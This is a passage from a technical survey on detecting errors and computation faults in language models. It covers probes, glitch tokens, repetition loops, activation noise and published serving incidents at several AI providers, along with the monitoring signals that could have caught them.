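In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied arithmetic problems of two to four steps rather than factual questions. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding one or using the wrong unit, and let the model continue. The probes had to distinguish these contexts from correct ones. For comparison, the researchers computed six signals from the tokens the model wrote next, including the highest entropy and the average surprisal.

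| Model | Probe detects the inserted error | Best output signal detects it | Probe predicts a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probes detected almost every inserted error, and their AUC stayed above 0.91 when they were tested on problems or kinds of error absent from their training. The model's own output gave little sign of the error. In reasoning mode, the highest entropy was lower after an error than without one.

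The comparison is somewhat unfair to output confidence because the six signals cover only what the model wrote after the error. None of them includes the surprisal of the inserted wrong number, which would be the most direct test for a drop in confidence.

The last column shows the more important limit on probes, which is that the same probe that detected the error couldn't predict whether it would spoil the final answer. The estimate for any one model is fairly rough, because only problems the model solved without an inserted error could count as spoiled. The percentages that Goel and colleagues report are consistent with 86 problems per condition, of which the models solved at most about 27 without an inserted error. But all five figures are close to 0.5, so a strong relation is unlikely.

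Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer TriviaQA questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. The model accepted 68% of its wrong answers. The log-probability of the original tokens did not predict which wrong answers the model would reject (AUC 0.48, where 0.5 is chance). Confidence stated in words was a better predictor (AUC 0.74). A probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer reached an AUC of 0.96, although the network computes these activations before it processes the request to check.

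So the activations contain an assessment of the answer that the token probabilities don't reflect. However, this probe predicts only whether the model will reject an error. Because it is trained on the model's own verdicts, it would miss the wrong answers that the model accepts, which are the hardest ones for a monitor to detect. A probe can also be trained on labels of what is true, but it can only detect errors that leave a trace in the activations.

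A probe takes little compute to run. For Llama-3.1-8B, it needs one weight for each of 4,096 activations, plus a constant. Getting access to the activations and training the probe are harder. People who use a model only through a provider's service usually can't see its activations, so the provider would have to run the probe. Because the weights fit one layer of one model, a new model needs a new probe and a new search for the best layer.

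The training also requires labeled examples. Goel and colleagues could easily generate 1,400 arithmetic examples with a program. Labeling long factual answers takes more work, because a person or an automated system has to check each claim. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which trains probes to score every token of a long answer, relies on an annotation pipeline that marks individual entities as supported or hallucinated.

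Acting on a probe's score can take more compute than calculating it. Goel and colleagues sampled several continuations whenever the probe fired and kept the one with the least error-like activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong, but inference took about ten times as much compute.

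## Faults inside the model: under-trained tokens, repetition and disturbed activations

Faults in the model's own state are easier to study than factual errors, because experimenters can often cause them on purpose and don't first have to decide which answers are wrong. They can type a token the model hardly saw in training, repeat a sentence in the prompt, or add noise to the network's activations. In each case, the software runs as written, but the next-token distribution stops fitting the context. An under-trained token usually lowers confidence, and a repetition loop raises it. Noise mostly raised the probability of the disturbed text in the one experiment that measured this.

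### How a token can miss training

Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, often using a different, smaller collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent pairs of adjacent tokens into new ones. A string that was common in the tokenizer's text therefore gets its own token, even if it hardly appears in the model's training text. Tokens that the model rarely sees in training are called under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens.

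Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced some under-trained tokens to their origin. StarCoder2, an open model for code, has long run-together pieces of "lorem ipsum" in its vocabulary because of a single document that illustrated how long a Java variable name can be. Merging also leaves under-trained fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has tokens for the username "TheNitromeFan" and for "TheNitrome", which rarely appears in tokenized text because the tokenizer merges it into the longer name.

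The problem gets worse when developers reuse a tokenizer built for other data. Land and Bartolo tested the 2% most suspicious tokens in each model:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 |

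### Finding under-trained tokens

The search starts with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. Most models have two per token. The network uses the input embedding when the token occurs in the text and the output embedding to calculate the token's logit.

A token's input embedding receives gradient updates only when the token occurs in the training data. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so the input embedding of an absent token gradually approaches zero. An input embedding with a very small norm therefore suggests that its token is under-trained.

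Output embeddings behave differently because each training step changes all of them, lowering the logits of the tokens that didn't occur. Tokens that never occur all move in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as numbered placeholders, to get a reference vector u. They then compute each token's cosine distance from it:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

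where e is the token's output embedding. A small distance means that the token resembles the unused ones. They rely on this measure when a model uses the same embeddings for input and output.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo check the suspicious tokens by prompting. They use three prompts that make the model almost certain to repeat a normal token. One shows about twenty identical trials of a device that copies its input. The model writes three tokens after each prompt, and they record the highest probability that the tested token reaches at any of these positions. They count the token as under-trained if that probability is below 1%, which is a surprisal above 4.61 nats. A normal token's surprisal would be close to zero.

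To see how many tokens the 2% cut-off misses, the researchers ran the prompts on nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary. Of the 49,575 tokens tested, 191 failed, and 175 of these were among the 993 ranked most suspicious by their embeddings. Testing only those 993 would therefore have found 92% of the failures. OLMo's developers had published its training data, and the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in it.

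A low output probability doesn't always mean that a token is under-trained. In these tests, the start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba model never had a probability above about one in 100 million, which is a surprisal of at least 18.4 nats. The embeddings show that the marker did occur in training. The model reads it at the start of a text but never has to write it.

### Whether current models still have them

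In the models that Land and Bartolo tested, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. A more recent paper, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, and classed a much higher share, 12% to 20%, as glitch tokens.

Part of the increase comes from a broader definition. Tang and colleagues count a token if the model fails to copy it, spell it or state its length in characters. A token can be common in training and still be hard to spell, because the network receives an embedding instead of letters. Copying failures alone make up 7% to 10% of the vocabulary, but even this test is stricter, because the model gets one greedy attempt and must match the string exactly. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11,733 tokens failed it, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary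 of the same size. The 2026 figures show that current models still mishandle many tokens, but not whether severe under-training has become more or less common.

Mishandled tokens matter mainly when the task depends on the exact string. Tang and colleagues asked five models to copy sentences that each contained a glitch token, and the models succeeded 39.5% of the time. Replacing the glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same text raised the success rate to 65.7%. On four standard benchmarks, only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. The replacement applied to 489 of these cases and changed whether the answer was right in seven of them.

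*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that more than 2% of all tokens in three real-world data sets were glitch tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.9% of questions, since each question has many tokens. The models and definitions differ, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often users encounter the problem.

The evidence for closed models is weaker. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many known under-trained strings, and that the GPT-4o family had new ones. For newer systems, Tang and colleagues cite posts by users. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the open weights of GPT-oss to infer what OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on. A reader objected that the size of an embedding reflects several things besides how often its token occurred, and that Finke's reasoning about weight decay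 may not hold if the model shares its input and output embeddings.

In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a user reports strange replies from Claude Opus 5 to a message consisting of "see the below" and a dash. All the words are common, so an under-trained token probably isn't the cause. The user suggests that Claude is continuing what looks like an unfinished prompt. The bug report cited for GPT-6 describes an endless repetition loop, which can also start from ordinary tokens.

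### What an under-trained token does to confidence

The prompting test works because the experimenter knows which token should come next. In ordinary use, nobody knows the correct token, and the log contains only the one the model wrote instead. That token may have low surprisal, but the entropy at its position could still reveal the problem.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, used entropy to search for glitch tokens. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy at the position where the copy should appear. Starting from one token t₀, they estimate the entropy for its 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding space:

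H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e(t) − e(t₀))

The gradient ∇H shows how entropy changes with the embedding. The search tests the most promising neighbours and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. On average over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it selected failed every copying test. Among 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, fewer than 100 would fail even the looser copying test of Tang and colleagues.

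High entropy therefore seems to accompany copying failures. But some of the method's success may come from searching among neighbouring tokens, because glitch tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space. The method was also only about 10% better than earlier ones, which relied on the embeddings.

A misread token can also lead to a fluent answer whose wording shows no uncertainty. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model given "fort awesome" correctly described a library of icons, but when given "fortawesome" it described a game about building forts.

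They also measured how much a glitch token disturbs the text that follows. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote passages of about 200 tokens that each contained one glitch token, and the tested models scored them before and after the repair. The total surprisal of the next 32 tokens fell by 3.8% on average. To see how small this is, suppose those tokens average 2 nats each, with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The repair then removes 2.4 nats from a total of 64, while the total normally varies by about 11. It would take some 200 passages for the difference to reach three standard deviations. (The average includes tokens that the repair couldn't fix or that the model had merely miscounted, so severely under-trained tokens may do more damage.)

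Surprisal fell by 8.4% over the whole passage. The text before the glitch token can't have changed, and the text after it probably improved by no more than the 3.8%. Most of the remaining drop must come from the glitch token, which the model gave a much lower probability than the equivalent sequence of normal tokens. A monitor would therefore have to score the user's text as well as the model's reply. Unusual names that the model has learned well would also stand out in the user's text, so with access to the weights, it would be better to list suspicious tokens in advance from their embeddings.

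### Repetition loops

Land and Bartolo's prompts use repetition to raise a token's probability. The same effect can trap a model in a loop once it starts repeating its own output.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the context and measured the probability of "A" after "Answer is". It rose from 0.03 to almost 1, so the surprisal of "A" fell from 3.5 nats to nearly zero. Ten repetitions greatly increased the probability of a sentence in every model tested, from 125 million parameters upwards. The probability begins to rise even when only one token recurs.

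*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences with a higher initial probability gain more probability from each repetition. Greedy decoding chooses likely tokens, so the sentences it produces are the most likely to recur. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) measured the effect in freely generated text and found it strong under greedy decoding, even for phrases of several tokens, and weaker under random sampling.

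Temperature strongly affects how long a repetition loop lasts. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase, and at each position the expected token has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has 0.001. At temperature 1, the chance of leaving the loop is about 1% per repetition, so the loop lasts about a hundred repetitions on average. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between the two probabilities, so the chance falls to about 0.001% per repetition, and with greedy decoding it is zero.

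Reasoning models also get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open ones, including Phi-4 reasoning and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's, on AIME problems. All of them looped at low temperatures, and distilled models looped much more than the model they were trained to imitate. The proposed explanation is that a model makes similar small errors from one step to the next, and low-temperature decoding amplifies them into a loop. A higher temperature makes loops less likely, but users then have to accept extra randomness just to avoid them.

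Loops also occur in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies models that listen and talk at the same time. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple", which hadn't occurred before, the more often two models said it over the next 20 seconds. In spontaneous loops, the dominant word had already become more frequent before the loop began. A loop can therefore build up gradually, with no single position where the output visibly goes wrong.

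An alarm triggered only by drops in confidence will miss a loop, because entropy and surprisal both fall as the text repeats. At most, it might go off at the first occurrence of the phrase, when "A" still has a surprisal of 3.5 nats. Filters that favour confident traces could make matters worse. A reasoning trace that repeats one sentence word for word should have very high group confidence, so the online filter of Fu and colleagues would let it continue while stopping traces with better reasoning.

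The model's prediction inside a loop can be reasonable, because a document that has repeated the same sentence ten times in a row will probably repeat it again. The damage comes from feedback, as the sampler adds each predicted sentence to the context and this strengthens the next prediction.

Like the typicality test, a useful alarm needs both a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit will also flag tables, standard code and quotations from the prompt, which are legitimately predictable. For exact loops, counting repeated phrases in the output is simpler and doesn't require probabilities.

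### Disturbing the activations on purpose

With glitch tokens and loops, researchers have to judge from the output whether something went wrong. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) create the fault themselves, so they know its exact location and strength.

They put two copies of a sentence in a prompt, labelled A and B, and disturbed the network's activations for the tokens of one copy without changing the text. At every layer, they applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to the outputs of the network's two main components, attention and the feed-forward block. Dropout sets each number to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average unchanged. Gaussian noise adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each output value. They then asked the model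 which sentence had been perturbed and took the most likely next token as its answer.

The tests covered eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. When the disturbance was strong enough, all of them chose the right copy at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Most models still reached 90% when the sentences had three tokens instead of the standard 15.

Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether models were locating the disturbance or were simply drawn to the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked an easy question, such as which was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could detect the disturbance and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly.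 For Qwen3-32B, the range for dropout was p = 0.18 to 0.54. Stronger dropout began to damage comprehension.

### Did the disturbed text look less likely?

The simplest explanation would be that the model assigned a lower probability to the disturbed copy. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this in two ways, both with the disturbance in copy B.

They first compared the disturbed copy, B, with the intact copy, A. The model gave B a much higher probability because B repeated a sentence that had just appeared. A rule that picked the less likely copy as the disturbed one would therefore have wrongly chosen A.

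It is fairer to compare copy B with and without the disturbance, since both versions follow the same text. In most models, the sentence's probability rose under both dropout and Gaussian noise, whereas it should have fallen if noise simply made the sentence look odd. A monitor that averaged surprisal over the sentence would have reported slightly higher confidence, even though the models could locate the fault almost perfectly.

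Fornasiere and colleagues conjecture, but have not shown, that the prompt led the models to expect a disturbed sentence after a normal one. The intact copy may also have mattered, because it makes the next words easy to predict, and ordinary text has no such copy. The comparison used only the probability of the whole sentence, so entropy or the surprisal at single tokens might still have revealed the fault.

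Detection was less reliable when the models saw only one sentence and were asked whether it had been disturbed. At the greatest strength in each model's range, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise. The false-alarm rate on undisturbed sentences was as high as 12.6%. If one sentence in a thousand were faulty, that rate would produce about 130 false alarms for each correct detection, even if the models detected 96% of faults. Olmo3.1-32B hardly ever answered yes, although it located disturbances well when it had two copies to compare. Direct preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had made it more inclined to answer no to any question without a clear answer.

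Most models could also learn to tell dropout from noise using labelled examples in the prompt, and three exceeded 75% accuracy. The activations therefore carry information about the kind of fault as well as its presence. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could separate the two without relying on the model's answer to a question.

Real faults may look quite different from this disturbance. The researchers applied it at every layer and to a whole sentence, while a hardware error might change a single number once. The disturbance does resemble a computation fault in one respect, because the activations were no longer those that the weights would normally produce. Comparing the token probabilities with those from a run without the noise would reveal it, provided that the comparison covered rises in probability as well as falls.

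### Neurons that set the spread

Even in an undisturbed model, entropy depends partly on neurons that change how confident the model is but mostly leave its preferred token the same. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

They do this indirectly. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final internal vector by the output embeddings, and some directions of that vector barely affect the logits. Entropy neurons write mainly in those directions, so they hardly change the logits directly. But just before the multiplication, a step called LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard length. If an entropy neuron has made the vector longer, the rescaling shrinks everything else in it, including the part that determines the logits.

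Suppose the neuron adds a component √3 times as long as the rest of the vector, at a right angle to it. The total length doubles, since √(1 + 3) = 2, and LayerNorm then halves the useful part. If we ignore small learned corrections, this halves all the logits, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2. At position A, as in the earlier example, the entropy rises from 0.17 to 0.80 nats. The ranking of the tokens by probability doesn't change.

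Entropy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a model is working properly. It can rise while the model still ranks the right token first, and it can be low even when a misread token or a loop has spoiled the ranking. A fault that affected only the entropy neurons would leave greedy output almost unchanged, but random sampling would pick unlikely tokens more or less often. The z test would miss such a fault, but comparing entropy with past values for similar inputs could reveal it.

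## Serving faults at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of computation faults in their public services. Both accounts describe the causes and symptoms, but neither includes token probabilities from the affected answers, so any claim about what a confidence monitor would have recorded is inferred from how the faults worked.

### ChatGPT in February 2024

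On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began producing strings of words that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company began investigating reports at 11:40 p.m., identified the issue seven minutes later and declared the service normal at 7:14 the next morning.

OpenAI (2024) traced the fault to an optimization. It reported that inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. As a result, ChatGPT chose slightly wrong numbers, which the model uses to represent tokens.

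This description fits two errors. The kernels may have computed the right probabilities and then returned the wrong token number. Suppose that at position A the sampler picked the token with probability 0.97, but the software returned its neighbour in the vocabulary list, which had a probability of one in a million. The surprisal would be 13.8 nats at a position with an entropy of 0.17, and a handful of such tokens would trigger the excess-surprisal test. Alternatively, the kernels may have miscalculated the logits. The server would then have computed the wrong token as likely, and the token's excess surprisal would have been close to zero.

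In both cases, the wrong words became part of the context for later text. Models usually become less certain when continuing nonsense, as Holtzman and colleagues saw with GPT-2, so average entropy would probably have risen within a few sentences. By then, any reader could have seen that the text was broken, though a monitor might have alerted OpenAI sooner than its users did.

### Three faults at Anthropic

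In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate bugs. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the two later bugs arose on TPUs.

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Lost top token |
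|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| First fix or rollback | September 4 | September 2 | September 4 |
| Other companies' platforms | Slightly affected | Not affected | Not affected |

The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

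About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a 0.8% error rate can affect this many users, because someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted if each is routed independently. In practice the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server would probably be sent there again with the next one. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

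The second bug came from misconfigured TPU servers. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in the context. Besides the Thai greeting, the symptoms included Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code.

The third bug could remove the most likely token before sampling. Some later papers treat it and the second bug as a single fault, perhaps because both reached TPU servers within about a day of each other. Anthropic describes them separately, as does InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The distinction matters here because the second bug gave a wrong token too much probability rather than removing the right one.

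Anthropic's understanding of the faults also changed during the investigation. On September 9, Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed only two issues and said the second had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later the company added Opus 3. The postmortem confirms the lost-token bug only for Haiku 3.5. Engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

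### How the most likely token disappeared

The third bug began with an older problem. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when the sampler should always pick it. A mismatch in numerical precision caused the error.

Claude's next-token probabilities are in bf16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven. A default setting lets the compiler save time by running some of the bf16 operations in fp32. Two operations that should agree on the highest probability can then get different answers.

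A hypothetical example shows how this can remove the most likely token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.4010. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can only represent numbers about 0.002 apart, so 0.4010 is rounded to 0.4004. One operation uses fp32 and computes the highest probability as 0.4010. The next operation keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses the bf16 values, so it removes the most likely token because 0.4004 is below 0.4010.

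Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero in December. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the precision setting and concluded that the compiler was working as designed. They rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and to better handle probabilities at the edge of the top-p cutoff. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

The workaround had accidentally been hiding another bug. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities for a single position are spread across many chips, and sorting them takes time. Anthropic had therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but accepts some mistakes among the least likely ones, where they shouldn't affect quality. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation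 returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which had become much faster, and moved some other operations to fp32.

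### What the log-probabilities would have shown

A server can record raw log-probabilities, computed from the logits before temperature, top-k and top-p are applied, or processed log-probabilities, computed from the distribution the sampler draws from after truncation and rescaling. For the lost-top-token fault, this choice determines whether the log contains any sign of the problem.

If the token whose probability is 0.97 is lost at position A, the sampler has to pick one of the three remaining tokens, each with a raw probability of 0.01. The raw record would show a surprisal of 4.61 nats and an excess of 4.44. If the server rescales the remaining probabilities, each of the three tokens gets 0.33. The processed surprisal is then 1.10 nats, which equals the entropy, so the excess is zero.

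The next word is less certain after the textbook prompt "So long and thanks for". If the sampler drops "all", the most likely remaining word is "the".

| | Position A | "So long and thanks for" |
|---|---|---|
| Lost token's probability | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Raw probability of the token drawn | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Its processed probability | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Raw surprisal | 4.61 nats | 1.11 nats |
| Processed surprisal | 1.10 nats | 0.53 nats |
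| Entropy without the fault | 0.17 nats | 1.21 nats |
| Processed entropy with the fault | 1.10 nats | 0.94 nats |

In the processed numbers, position A looks like an ordinary choice between three options. Its entropy is 1.10 nats instead of 0.17, but 1.10 is a common value and the log doesn't contain the 0.17 for comparison. At the textbook position, entropy falls, so the fault would look like a small gain in confidence. "The" is also a good continuation there. Losing the top token does serious damage mainly where the model had only one good option, and raw log-probabilities show the loss best at those positions.

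Even in the raw log-probabilities, one rare token is conclusive only at temperature zero. Recording both raw and processed log-probabilities would allow a more direct check. Top-k and top-p never remove the most likely token, so if the top-ranked raw token were missing from the processed distribution even once, that would reveal a fault without any statistics. The check would need exceptions for rules that deliberately ban tokens, such as those that enforce an output format, and for near-ties that rounding can reverse. This bug's behaviour also changed with the surrounding operations, so adding the check to the code might have made the bug disappear.

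For the corrupted output, surprisal and entropy depend on how much probability the wrong token received, which Anthropic describes only as high. If a Thai token took half the probability at position A and the other tokens kept their proportions, its surprisal would be 0.69 nats and the entropy would rise from 0.17 to 0.78 nats. This is a drop in confidence, but a harmless choice between two words would look the same. If the token took nearly all the probability, confidence would not drop, as in the earlier example of the swapped entries.

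This assumes that the error occurred before the server recorded its probabilities. If it had occurred between the raw and processed values, the raw record would have shown a Thai token with a tiny probability, and the two records would have differed sharply.

A drop in confidence could also appear just after the wrong token. An English answer that has suddenly switched to Thai could continue in either language, so entropy at the next position would probably be high even if the server computed it correctly. A monitor might then flag the token after the error instead of the error itself. Checking the characters directly is an easier way to detect this symptom. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, though such a test wouldn't catch a syntax error made of ordinary symbols.

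The misrouted requests are the hardest case to judge, because the postmortem doesn't explain how the long-context configuration made short requests worse. The sampler presumably drew correctly from whatever distribution those servers computed, so excess surprisal would have averaged zero. Average entropy may have risen or fallen, which an engineer could check by comparing similar short requests on the two kinds of server. If the average entropy of an answer normally had a standard deviation of 0.3 nats and the wrong configuration shifted it by 0.02, about 2,000 misrouted answers would make the difference three standard errors. The real shift is unknown and may have been zero.

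### Why ordinary evaluations missed the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to a small group first. None of this caught the degradation users were reporting.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark usually grades the final answer, so a stray character or odd word in the middle doesn't lower the score if the model carries on correctly. *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* describes a more extreme case. A bug had scrambled the KV cache, the stored intermediate results a model uses to refer back to earlier tokens, yet accuracy on an evaluation was still 75%. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models can ignore noise in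 the cache much as people ignore irrelevant details in an exam question. The result does show that a model can get a respectable score despite a serious software fault.

Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 80% of questions correctly. Its score on a test of 1,000 questions would then have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If misrouting affected 0.8% of requests and made a correct answer to those requests ten percentage points less likely, overall accuracy would fall by 0.08 points. The test would need more than two million questions for that loss to reach three standard deviations. At the peak, when 16% of requests were affected, it would still need about 5,600.

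The routing error existed only in the production system, so an evaluation that sent its requests straight to a correctly configured server would have missed it, no matter how many questions it included.

The user reports were hard to interpret, too. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random deterioration. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Summary statistics of raw log-probabilities might have been useful, since engineers can compare them between servers without reading the text. They would have helped most with the lost top token and probably least with the corrupted output.

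Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

InfoQ quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic tests that each check one piece of code in isolation. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, and the planned remedies were mostly more evaluations. He has a point, because checking that the top token survives takes less computation and is far less noisy than grading thousands of answers. But this bug came and went with the batch size and the neighbouring operations, so a unit test could have passed every time while the live service failed.

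### Comparable incidents in 2026

Faults of this kind are common in the software that runs language models. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines (2025)* examined 929 bugs from the public records of several such programs and found that more than 35% had symptoms other than a crash. *Ekka (2026)*, which covers automatic diagnosis of such bugs, calls them silent errors because the program keeps running and returns a well-formed but wrong answer.

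Complaints about quality don't always come from a computation fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again describes three overlapping causes, all in the product built around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction to keep answers short. A bug had also deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. Each token was presumably a correct draw given the text and settings that the model received, so the excess-surprisal test would have found nothing. As before, internal evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. In a broader set run later, the instruction about length lowered scores by 3% on one test.

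A case at the Israeli developer AI21 Labs supports the inference that a computation fault can leave confidence high. Gardin's *One token to corrupt them all* describes how the company's Jamba Reasoning 3B model occasionally produced gibberish with high confidence during reinforcement learning, which an alarm for low confidence would have missed. When memory ran short, vLLM, an open-source program for running models, misclassified new requests, which corrupted the model's stored state.

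Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, found a useful signal related to confidence. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's own account, reports that users of GLM-5 saw garbled text, repetition and rare characters during programming tasks. Engineers couldn't reproduce these faults in an ordinary test environment, but when they simulated the heavy load of the live service, three to five requests in 10,000 went wrong.

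They detected the bad answers through speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. A cheap draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together and accepts those that agree well enough with its own probabilities. In the standard version, the chance of accepting a proposed token is

Σ min(p(v), q(v))

where p is the main model's distribution and q is the draft's. The chance is 1 if the two are identical. If the draft has the correct distribution at position A but the main model has lost its top token and rescaled the rest, the chance falls to 0.03. Acceptance can therefore reveal a fault that the processed log-probabilities hide, because the draft provides a second opinion on the same position.

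Zhipu found that garbled text had unusually few accepted tokens per check, and repetitive text had unusually many. Its servers now stop an answer if the average number of accepted tokens per check falls below 1.4 after 128 tokens, or if the share of accepted tokens exceeds 0.96. An isolated fault would barely change the average. If three tokens are normally accepted per check, one failed check in 128 tokens lowers the average only from 3 to about 2.95.

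The main cause was that one group of processors was still writing a request's KV cache into memory that another group had already reused. Stricter timing rules reduced the rate of anomalies by at least 70%.

A cache fault at Cloudflare, which hosts other companies' models, had a more serious result. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 155 answers between August 27 and September 9 contained text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the fault to a wrong configuration that triggered a bug in SGLang, another open-source program for running models. The service accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the processors that read them had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. Its tests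 relied on checks such as status codes, and a security researcher eventually reported the leak.

Neither account gives token probabilities, but the leaked text could easily have looked normal in a confidence log. Text from another customer is usually coherent, and if it is in the model's cache, the model will treat it as part of the context and may repeat it with high confidence. The model could have given the leaked words a low probability only if it had processed the receiving customer's actual prompt.

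## Checking a provider's tokens against a trusted recomputation

Cloudflare's leaked text would probably have stood out if a second server had scored it using only the right customer's prompt. A verifier can make this comparison with a reference computation, running a trusted copy of the same model over the prompt and the provider's returned tokens to get the probability each token should have had.

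The model's uncertainty is the same in both runs, so a large difference between them suggests a computation fault. In the earlier example of the swapped entries, the Thai word has a surprisal of 0.03 nats in the faulty server's log. If its correct probability was one in a million, its surprisal in the reference is 13.8 nats.

Checking the text takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier already has every token and can process them all in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of generation. The verifier can also save compute by checking only a small random sample of answers, since a misconfigured server will usually affect many of them.

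### Why two sound runs disagree

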